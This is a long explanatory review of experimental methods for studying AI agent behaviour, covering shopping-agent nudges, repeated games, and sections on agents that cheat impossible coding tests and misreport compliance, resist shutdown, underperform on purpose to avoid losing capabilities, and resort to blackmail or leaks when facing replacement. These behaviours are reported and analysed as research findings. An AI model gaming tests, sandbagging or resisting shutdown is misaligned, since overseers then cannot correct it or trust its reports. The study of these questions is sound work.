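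This is the most defensible of the three positions, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the two groups can work separately. It also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A researcher who examined the shopping agent's internal processing might find a number that is always lowest for the pair it buys. The number could be a cost that the agent sensibly minimises or a reward that it perversely minimises, and only an assumption about what the number represents can decide between them.

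Sobotka and colleagues' experiment shows how behavioural tests and probes can correct each other. The researchers only had to change the labels to discover that the preference for A follows the letter, which required no access to activations. They needed probes to find out whether information about the opponent had reached the activations at all, and payoffs, a behavioural measure, to see how much the models lost by playing as they did.

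## Changing one feature of the environment at a time

Prices, ratings, badges and the order of the products could all sway an agent in a web shop, much as the labels did in Sobotka and colleagues' games. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, software that changes such features selectively, and used it to test 17 language models as shoppers.

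### How ABxLab alters a page

ABxLab sits between the website and the agent. Whenever the agent opens a page, the software

1. fetches the page from the shop
2. changes one element in its code, for example by replacing the price or adding a line under the product's title
3. passes the altered page to the agent
4. records what the agent does next.

The intervention function *I*: *O* → *O* takes an observation from the set *O* of possible observations and returns one from the same set. If the shop would have produced *o*, the agent receives *õ* = *I*(*o*). In a control trial, *I* returns the page unchanged. The shop itself stays the same, so researchers don't have to build a new website for every experiment.

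The experiments used OneStopMarket, a mock shop for testing web agents. Each agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to add the best product to the cart. A run ended when the agent added a product or after ten actions. In one published example, ABxLab added a line to the page of a $38.99 headset stating that buyers could not return it. The agent copied this line into its notes, along with the price and a 70% rating from two reviews, then switched to the other tab.

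Cherep and colleagues selected 50 pairs of products. Both products in a pair came from the same category, their ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. The researchers left out products with titles such as "top-rated", which would have acted as nudges themselves. They then wrote ten short messages, two of each type:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
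| Authority | The review site Wirecutter's top pick in its category |
| Social proof | A best seller |
| Scarcity | A limited edition |
| Negative framing | A newer version is available |
| Incentive | Buy one, get one free |

The researchers tested every message with every pair of products, placing it on the first product, the second, or neither. This gives 10 × 50 × 3 = 1,500 trials per model. They ran three such sets on 17 models, for 76,500 trials, and follow-up experiments brought the total to more than 80,000.

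### Reading an effect in percentage points

To separate the influences, the researchers used a linear probability model. Let *Y*ₜₚ be 1 if the agent buys product *p* in trial *t*, and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form,

*Y*ₜₚ = β₁ First + β₂ Rated + β₃ Cheaper + β₄ Nudged + αₜ + εₜₚ.

Each named variable is 1 if the product has that feature (for example, the agent viewed it first or it has the better rating) and 0 otherwise. A negative message on one product counts as a nudge towards the other. The term αₜ represents everything the two products in a trial share, and εₜₚ represents random variation. In the full model, the effect of one feature can also depend on the others.

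Subtracting one product's equation from the other's removes αₜ. If the other features are evenly balanced, β₃ is then the share of trials in which the agent buys the cheaper product minus the share in which it buys the more expensive one. For example, if an agent buys the cheaper product in 60 of 100 trials and the more expensive one in the other 40, the effect is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. The effect is 0 for an agent that ignores price and 100 for one that always buys the cheaper product.

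A linear model is easy to interpret, but it can predict impossible values. Adding o4 Mini's four effects gives a product with every advantage a lead of 113 points, when the largest possible lead is 100. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a logistic model, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Its estimates correlated at about 0.93 with those of the linear model.

### Matching the ratings, then the prices

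For the second set of trials, Cherep and colleagues selected new pairs in which both products had the same rating. For the third, they kept these pairs and used ABxLab to make the prices equal too. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

| Shopper | First viewed | Better rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, ratings matched | Nudged | Nudged, ratings and prices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
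| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-5 bought the cheaper product in about 62% of trials when ratings could differ, and in about 88% when they matched. When prices matched as well, the messages had a much larger effect. The researchers conclude that many agents use cues in a ranked order, looking first at ratings, then at price if the ratings tie, and then at a message or the order of the products if the prices tie too. This resembles the "take the best" rule from research on human search.

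If agents in the third set had been responding to something that goes with a low price, such as a plainer design, rather than to the price itself, they should still have favoured the formerly cheaper product after ABxLab made the prices equal. None of the 17 models did so to a significant degree.

The evidence for a ranked order is weaker than it looks. Part of the change between the first two sets may come from the new products, because only the step from the second set to the third kept the products fixed. An agent that always weighs ratings and price together could also produce the same pattern. For example, a hypothetical agent might value a better rating at 3 units and a lower price at 2, and buy the cheaper product with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is that product's total lead in units.

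| Situation | Lead of the cheaper product, *d* | Probability of buying it |
|---|---|---|
| The cheaper product is also better rated | 5 | 0.99 |
| The cheaper product is worse rated | −1 | 0.27 |
| The ratings match | 2 | 0.88 |

If the first two situations are equally common, the agent buys the cheaper product 63% of the time, a price effect of 26 points. With matched ratings, the effect is 76 points. These figures are almost exactly the same as GPT-5's, although the invented agent never ranks its cues. An agent with a strict ranking would ignore price whenever the ratings differed, so its price effect in the first set would be close to zero. Matching therefore shows that ratings partly mask the effect of price, but it doesn't show that price only breaks ties.

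A follow-up experiment with six models gives better evidence of a simple rule about price itself. Once a product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further made the agents only modestly more likely to choose it. They apparently responded more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was.

### When following a cue is reasonable

Cherep and colleagues call agents "strongly biased choosers", but their measure of overall sensitivity includes a preference for cheaper and better-rated products, which many users would want. The agents had to find the best product for a user they knew nothing about, so it was sensible to consider price and rating. The researchers cite earlier research in which customer ratings often matched objective quality poorly. This is a good reason to rely on ratings less heavily than o4 Mini did (an effect of 81 points), but it doesn't make the lower-rated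 product a better choice.

Some of the messages are also more than nudges. A free second item changes what the buyer gets for the money, and a ban on returns is a drawback. The Wirecutter message, which had the largest effect, reports a reviewer's verdict, and that is evidence of quality if it is true. The response to "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is harder to defend for products that few people need twice, such as mirrors and digital cameras. With ratings and prices matched, the offer's effect was 49 points for durable goods, not far below the 58 points for food and other consumables.

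The effect of a message also depends on what the agent assumes about the user. Endorsements had almost no effect when the prompt described a user who distrusted expert recommendations, but the agents followed endorsements almost every time when it described a user who valued such recommendations highly.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured a message's effect on an agent as a price premium. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the added sentence, whether the sentence was a neutral fact or a claim that more than 10,000 customers had bought the product, so a test at equal prices would have missed the difference between them. GPT-4o's choices became evenly split at a premium of about 2% with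 the neutral sentence and about 13% with the sales claim.

Buecheler and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o took some account of what a message said. A recommendation from audio experts was worth a premium of about 20% on headphones but only 2% on a coffee machine. They stress that a high premium doesn't by itself show an irrational bias, because an endorsement may carry information.

Describing the same fact in two ways gives a cleaner test. One product's page stated that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's that 1 out of 10 returns it. GPT-4o accepted a premium of about 22% for the first wording, compared with 1.6% for GPT-4o mini and zero for Llama 3.3 70B, so not all models have this weakness.

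### Comparing one agent with a crowd

For a human baseline, Cherep and colleagues had 30 people make 50 choices each, covering the 1,500 trials of the first set. The average size of the four effects was about 7 points for people. Among the models, it ranged from 13 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people to the same cues.

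An average over a crowd can hide strong individual preferences. Suppose that 55 of 100 people always buy the cheaper product and 45 always buy the more expensive one, perhaps because they expect better quality. Price decides every purchase, but the crowd's average price effect is only 10 points, close to the 9.4 in the experiment. An agent that always buys the cheaper product over 1,500 runs scores 100. It is no more sensitive to price than any of these people, but its score is higher because it has the same preference in every run.

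Researchers could check for this by calculating a separate effect for each person. With 50 choices per person, chance would typically shift each estimate by about 14 points, so researchers could still recognise people who nearly always follow price. A wide spread of individual effects would mean that the average understates how strongly individuals respond.

The human estimates are also imprecise. Only the effect of the messages was statistically significant, so claims that an agent is ten times as sensitive as people are based on dividing a large number by a small and uncertain one. Participants who paid little attention would have lowered all four effects.

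Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, separates how consistently an AI model chooses from what it prefers. He had 28 AI models choose between New York hotels and fitted a logistic model to each one's bookings. If two AI models have the same preferences, the one that chooses more consistently gets larger weights for both price and review score. Dividing the weight for reviews by the weight for price cancels out this difference, and the result can be expressed in dollars.

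On this measure, one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 a night to GPT-5.4 and $500 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, at a reference price of $250. Estimates for the 20 models with reliable results ranged from $68 to $1,071. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they gave more weight to price or quality.

Published studies estimate that people value a review point at between zero and about $61. This suggests that the models give reviews more weight than people do, even after allowing for consistency. However, the human figures come from studies with different methods, and Kireyev did not test people on the same hotels. A fair comparison would need the same choices and separate estimates for each person.

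### Order effects

An effect of product order on an agent's choice is better evidence of arbitrary influence than an effect of price or ratings. ABxLab randomised the order of the two products, so the order carried no information about which was better. A tester can therefore call an order effect arbitrary without knowing how people would have chosen.

GPT-4.1 Nano's effect of 88.8 points means it bought the first product it viewed about 94% of the time, almost regardless of price or rating. Claude 3.5 Haiku more often bought the product it viewed second, with an effect of −35.4 points. Viewing order and tab position are both poor reasons to choose a product, but the experiment can't separate their effects because the product viewed first was always in the right-hand tab.

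With ratings and prices matched, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, and nearly all of these favoured the product they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's effect was −47.4, compared with −2.0 in the first set. Such a bias matters to the seller of the other product, but it may do the user little harm, because an agent has to break a near-tie somehow. Order does more harm when it overrides a real difference between products, as it did with GPT-4.1 Nano.

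Randomising the order of the options doesn't remove an agent's position bias, and can hide it. If an agent always takes the first of two products, it chooses each one half the time and looks indifferent between them. In Kireyev's hotel test, five small open-weight models chose the first option 88% to 100% of the time, so he left them out of his preference estimates.

Position also matters when an agent sees all the products on one page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a grid of eight products and randomised positions, prices, ratings and badges together. All three favoured the top row but preferred different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to select it. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, and the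 effect persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so results from one version may not hold for the next.

Allouah and colleagues also set tasks with a right answer, in which the products were identical except that one was cheaper. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper one more than a quarter of the time. These mistakes were much rarer with a 10% discount. Like order effects, they can be identified without a human baseline, because no user would want to pay more for the same product.

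### More reasoning and two kinds of nudge

Agents may resist arbitrary influences better when they reason for longer. In the basket game, GPT-5 accepted the default less often at higher reasoning effort. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affected agents' final choices mainly at lower reasoning effort.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning more directly, using six newer models. The agents shopped in a simulated grocery store and chose one of two products in each of six categories. In a third of the runs, one product was already selected. In another third, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The remaining runs had no nudge. Each model completed every condition 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with reasoning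 set to high. This made 3,600 runs, which the researchers count as separate agents, and 21,600 choices.

Half of the runs promoted one product in each pair and half the other, so an agent that ignored the nudges would have picked the promoted product 50% of the time. Across all models, agents without reasoning kept the default in an estimated 92% of choices, compared with 86% for agents with high reasoning. Agents chose the product with the satisfaction label in an estimated 96% of choices without reasoning and 98% with high reasoning.

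The researchers report these changes as odds ratios. The odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For defaults, the odds fell from about 11.5 to about 6, with an estimated odds ratio of 0.51. For the satisfaction label, reasoning multiplied the odds by 1.71. Near 100%, a small change in probability produces a large change in the odds, so this 71% increase in the odds means only about two more choices in every hundred.

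The averages also conceal large differences between models. The table shows the estimated share of choices that followed the nudge.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Satisfaction label, no reasoning | Satisfaction label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
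| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | nearly 100% |

With high reasoning, the default had no visible effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose 48% is close to chance. The default's effect also became clearly weaker for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The label's effect became clearly stronger only for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and slightly weaker for GPT-5.4. On average, the default's effect weakened and the label's effect strengthened, but no single model clearly showed both changes. Several models could hardly follow the label more often, because they already followed it almost every time without reasoning.

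Halimeh and colleagues interpret the results through dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, reflective kind. In their view, defaults act on automatic thinking and social cues act on reflective thinking, so more reasoning changes which nudges affect an agent without making it more robust. To test the reasoning setting, they had the models count letters in words, and accuracy rose from 80% to 99% with high reasoning. This confirms that the setting had an effect, but not that it switches a model between two human-like kinds of thinking.

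A simpler explanation, that the agent is using the available information better, fits the averages equally well. Preselection is weak evidence of a product's quality, while a satisfaction label is relevant if it is true, so an agent may have good reason to pay less attention to the first and more to the second. To test this, the researchers could have used a social cue without useful content, or told the agent that the store had assigned the labels at random. If reasoning still strengthened the response to such a label, that would be better evidence of a bias.

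The researchers adapted the experiment from a 2021 study of people and report that the agents responded more strongly than the people did. They had no human participants of their own, so the comparison is between separate experiments, and it involves a translated version of the shop. It again compares many runs of a few models with many people whose tastes vary.

### Control and realism

All these experiments simplify shopping so that a difference in choices has few possible causes. ABxLab's agents chose between two preselected products. The grid of eight products had no separate product pages, and the hotel test presented each hotel as a short card of text. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not apply to larger and more varied sets of options.

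Changing one element on the page can affect several of the agent's assumptions, even in a simple test. A lower price saves money but may also suggest lower quality. In the hotel test, GPT-5.4 Nano preferred somewhat more expensive rooms to the cheapest ones, other things being equal. The intervention measures the total effect of a price change and can't separate the effect of saving money from the effect of suggesting lower quality.

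The exact size of an effect often depends on details of the test. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason in writing before it booked reduced the value it placed on a review point from $1,020 to $147. But the six models that Kireyev tested in several formats kept broadly the same ranking from bargain hunters to quality seekers. Buecheler and colleagues found that rewording the task moved the premiums for strong messages by up to about 8 percentage points, but stronger sales claims still had higher premiums than weaker ones. The direction and ranking of effects are therefore more likely to hold in other settings than their exact sizes.

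A more realistic task can also change which features matter. Wadi and Ma suggest that when agents search for products as well as choose between them, the information displayed may matter more than a product's position. An order effect measured with two open tabs could then overstate how much rank matters in a full shop. But a live shop changes its prices, stock and sorting between runs, so two runs may differ in much more than the element the tester altered. An agent may, however, recognise a very bare page as a test.

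Testers can add realism in stages. They could first measure the order effect with two tabs, then let the agent search a saved copy of the shop, and then add reviews and more products. If the effect disappears when the agent runs its own search, testers know to examine the search step next. Going straight from two tabs to a live shop would change all of these conditions at once.

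## Building situations in which rival explanations predict different actions

In the hotel test, GPT-5.4 Nano preferred somewhat more expensive rooms to the cheapest ones. It may have taken a high price as a sign of quality, or it may just favour higher numbers. Changing the prices again can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same bookings. A tester could instead offer the same room in the same hotel at two prices. A model that takes price as a sign of quality then has no reason to pay more, while a model that favours higher numbers should still pick the more expensive offer.

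Testers should generally list the possible explanations, write down what each predicts under every condition they could create, and run the condition where the predictions differ most. They should record the predictions before seeing any results, because most explanations can be adjusted to fit a known result.

As with the listed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, each run multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the agent's action. If both predict that the agent will book the expensive room 70% of the time, that ratio is always 1. If the quality explanation predicts a 10% chance of booking the expensive room when the rooms are identical, and its rival predicts 90%, three bookings of the cheaper room in a row raise the odds in favour of the quality explanation 729-fold.

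Safety researchers need such tests because a worrying action can have an innocent cause. *Model Incrimination*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, notes that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, because confusion can produce the same action. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the best way to check a suspected motive. It also cautions that testers may not know everything such a change altered.

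### The last round of a repeated game

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prompt stated that there would be ten rounds and gave the current round number. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
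|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

In a ten-round game, a player can have two reasons to cooperate with a cooperative partner before the last round. It may value cooperation, or it may want to keep the partner cooperating in later rounds. Both reasons lead to the same moves in rounds one to nine, so a tester can't tell them apart from those rounds. Round ten is the last, so a player that cooperated only for future gain should defect then.

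Gemini 3 Pro did so in all 61 of its games. This strategy also earns the most points against some opponents. In Affonso's standard version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting.

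Game theorists take the argument further with backward induction. If both players will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine can't protect later cooperation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gemini 3 Pro took only the first step of this argument, which is reasonable for a player who expects its partner to reciprocate.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. This fits a model that returns cooperation and punishes defection through the last round, so it need not mean that the model was undecided. The figure combines ten kinds of cooperation game and many scripted opponents, some of which defect often. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and under 5% of the time after a defection. If it kept to those rates in round ten, it would cooperate 57% of the time when about 59% of its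 opponents had just cooperated.

Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for such models, something they pursue for its own sake. The low rate after a defection shows that they don't value cooperation with everyone. But Affonso concedes that the models may not apply backward induction. A model that plays tit-for-tat without considering that the game is about to end would make the same moves. The models' written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round, but stated reasons aren't enough to establish which explanation is correct.

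A game without a partner could separate the rival explanations. Suppose the game has ten rounds, and in each round the player can spend 2 points on maintenance to add 4 points to its income in the next round. Spending in round ten earns the player nothing because no round follows, and it benefits nobody else.

| Explanation | Last round of the dilemma, after the partner cooperated | Last round of the maintenance game |
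|---|---|---|
| Values cooperation with a cooperator | Cooperates | Stops paying |
| Overlooks that no round follows | Cooperates | Pays |
| Cooperates only for future gain | Defects | Stops paying |

If Opus 4.6 stopped paying in round ten but still cooperated in the dilemma, failure to think about the end would no longer be a good explanation for its cooperation. If it kept paying, it might both overlook the end and value cooperation. The tester could then remind it that nothing follows the current round and see whether it still cooperates. In Affonso's experiment, the frontier models played each opponent only once per game, so a new experiment should also repeat each game more times against partners that always reciprocate.

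### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

On an ordinary coding task, an agent that follows the user's specification and an agent that only tries to pass the tests can both succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates them by altering the tests in 103 short programming problems and 349 larger repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer so that it contradicts the specification. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different answer to the same question. An agent that follows the specification should fail, so the pass rate measures how often agents break the rules.

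An agent may pass the one-off version innocently because it believes the test shows what the user wants. An innocent pass is much less likely in the conflicting version, since no ordinary program gives two answers to the same question. GPT-5 passed 76% of the larger tasks in the one-off version and 54% in the conflicting version.

An agent that passes a faulty test may be prioritising the score over an instruction it understood, or it may be unsure which instruction takes priority. Zhong and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions to distinguish these explanations. The loose instructions told the agent to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. The strict instructions also told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, rather than shape its code to pass it.

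| Condition (conflicting tests) | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Short tasks, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Larger tasks, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Larger tasks, with an option to stop and ask for human help | 9% | 12% |

Unclear priorities can explain nearly all of GPT-5's cheating on the short tasks, but not all of o3's. Strict wording helped much less on the larger tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. The harness may be part of the reason. The agent had instructions to stop, but the harness kept reporting failed tests and waiting for another attempt. When they could end the run by asking for help, both OpenAI models cheated far less. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

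#### A later version with pressure and an auditor

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the test file, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They used three levels of pressure (none, repeated criticism for failure, and a threat of shutdown), each with and without a note that a human auditor would review every change. Each model attempted each task once in each of the six combinations.

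| Model | Cheated without the auditor note | Cheated with the note | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | no cases |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |

Two language models judged the traces and agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in 97% of the cheating episodes, so the cheating was rarely an oversight.

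The auditor note helps separate two other explanations. An agent that honestly thinks the tests take priority has little reason to act differently under review, while one that expects a reviewer to object should cheat less. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated less when given the note. However, the note mentioned edits to the test file, so the agent may also have learned from it what the user cared about. In the planned analysis of five models, neither the note nor pressure had a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were added later.

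Ozer and Nti then explicitly told all seven models that the specification came first, that they should not change their code to fit a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. Cheating fell to 0 of 280 episodes. In the matching original conditions, the five models that cheated had done so 88% of the time.

The result shows that every model could handle the conflict honestly. It is less informative about why they cheated before, because the new text set a priority, banned the shortcut and permitted failure all at once. An agent that was unsure what to do would comply, but so would one that prefers a high score and obeys direct bans. Stating only the priority would be a better test. Uncertainty about priorities also doesn't explain the misleading reports, since an agent that chose the tests in good faith could have said so. In 22% of the cheating episodes,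 both judges found that the report presented code that broke the specification as compliant.

Forbidding the shortcuts from the start also reduces the ambiguity. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on tasks derived from ImpossibleBench. In every condition, the instructions ended by forbidding agents to change or bypass tests or to treat test inputs as special cases, so an agent that cheated broke a stated rule.

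### Avoiding shutdown or finishing the task

In 2025, the research group Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with an attempt to shut them down. The agent had to solve maths problems, requesting each new one with a command. Partway through, it received a message that the next request would trigger a shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes Palisade's later tests of thirteen models, in which an agent counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

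At least three explanations predict that the agent will resist shutdown while its maths task is unfinished. The agent may want to survive, it may want to finish the maths, or it may not know whether the task or the shutdown takes priority.

Thorstad reports that when Palisade told the agent to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown came before everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied the position of the instruction as well as its wording, which may account for the difference.

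For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. The team counted a run as compliant only if the agent immediately made the request that would shut it down. Saving its work first counted as non-compliance, so the compliance rates are not comparable with Palisade's.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
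|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The last condition is the most informative because an agent that wants to survive should resist as much after the task as during it, while an agent that wants to finish its task, or is unsure about priorities, has no reason to resist once the task is done. There were no refusals in 1,000 runs, so the true refusal rate in this set-up is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs.

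Full compliance under the priority instruction is weaker evidence, because an agent with a mild wish to survive might still obey a clear order. The researchers had also told the agent to comply by continuing to request problems, so it may have complied more partly because it knew how. They concluded that the original environment provides little evidence of a survival drive, but they did not rule one out.

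It is also unclear whether the agents believed the threat. Under the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs. With an advance warning, fewer runs were non-compliant, but it raised this possibility in 89% of them.

A reader objected in the comments that wanting to finish the task doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent may resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task differs from a general tendency to avoid shutdown, and that the experiment gives evidence only of the former. The reader is right that disabling a shutdown is dangerous even when the agent does it only to finish a task. The distinction still affects the remedy, because clear priorities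 may stop an agent that is protecting one task but are less dependable against a general tendency.

A further condition could separate attachment to the task from attachment to survival while the task is unfinished. The tester would leave out the priority instruction and tell the agent that a replacement will complete the remaining problems equally well. An agent that cares only about getting the maths done can then allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind mentioned a replacement only together with the priority instruction, and that instruction alone produced full compliance.

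BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, left open whether resistance would return under greater task pressure or a different shutdown mechanism. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent would resist shutdown when continuing would cause a catastrophe.

#### Deliberate underperformance

The same question arises when a model appears to do badly on purpose. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, told models that they were being evaluated for deployment. A file in the environment stated that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would lose some of its knowledge and not be deployed. DeepSeek R1, which could score almost 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%.

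A model might do this to protect itself, or because it thinks the user wants a deployable model and therefore a low score. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence about finding out whether it could be deployed. The researchers removed this sentence and moved the warning to a change log, with a note that models would not see it there but the policy still applied. The rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3.

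The consequences for the model were formally the same, so self-preservation predicts continued underperformance. But the change also made the threat less prominent and suggested that the model was not supposed to act on it. Misreading the user is still the better explanation for R1, because R1's reasoning supports it. The case is weaker for o3 because outsiders can't read its full reasoning.

### Separating a threat to the agent from a threat to its goal

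Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models as office agents, each with a harmless business goal and access to email and sensitive information. In some scenarios the company planned to replace the agent with a newer model, and in others its new direction conflicted with the agent's goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted maliciously when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. The misconduct included blackmail and leaking confidential documents.

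These two pressures can form a factorial design, in which the tester runs every combination of the factors.

| Condition | If the agent protects only itself | If the agent protects only its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | No misconduct | No misconduct |
| Replacement only | Misconduct | No misconduct |
| Goal conflict only | No misconduct | Misconduct |
| Both | Misconduct | Misconduct |

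The most widely reported figures come from the condition that combined both pressures, where leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. Both motives predict high rates in this condition, so these figures can't separate them. The conditions with a single pressure can. Each pressure alone was enough to cause misconduct in at least some models, so neither motive explains all the results. jeybird248, in *Literature Review*, also notes that a threat of replacement was sufficient without a conflict of goals.

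The threat of replacement isolates self-preservation only if the new model will pursue the same goal. Otherwise an agent could resist replacement to protect its goal. The condition with neither pressure can show whether an agent misuses compromising information just because its inclusion in the scenario suggests that it matters. Gerson and Aditya advise against environments that point the model towards the action being studied, and a scenario in which only misconduct can succeed comes close to doing so.

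Unclear instructions explain less of the harmful behaviour here than in the shutdown experiment, because it did not reliably stop when Anthropic added explicit prohibitions.

The wording of the assigned goal may be a further cause. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when a Google DeepMind team removed language stressing the importance of the goal from safety tests. It also describes experiments by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz that used no such language and still found resistance on behalf of another model. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a good working history. Self-preservation can't directly explain this. Gemini 3 Flash may have been loyal to the other model or taken the friendly history as a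 hint about what to do.

Two factors with two settings each give four conditions, but realistic scenarios have many more features that could matter. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied twelve features, six strategic and six non-strategic. If an agent breaks rules to gain something, the strategic features should have a large effect. If it is confused or careless, the non-strategic features may matter as much. With two settings each, twelve features would give 4,096 combinations. Testers usually run only some of these and fit a statistical model that adds up the effect of each feature, though the model can miss combinations whose effect differs from that sum.

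Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against circular analysis, in which researchers pick a scenario because it produced striking behaviour and then use the same runs to measure how common that behaviour is. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges a related criticism of earlier work, that testers found the alarming cases by searching for them. Measuring effects on fresh runs removes the bias that comes from selecting lucky results, but the scenarios may still be unusual.

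### Explanations, predictions and results

| Behaviour | One explanation and its prediction | A rival and its prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in rounds 1 to 9 | Future gain: defects in round 10 | Values cooperation, or overlooks the end: still cooperates with a cooperator | Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 0% of last rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 in 57% |
| Cooperating in round 10 | Values cooperation: stops paying at the end of the maintenance game | Overlooks the end: keeps paying | Not tested |
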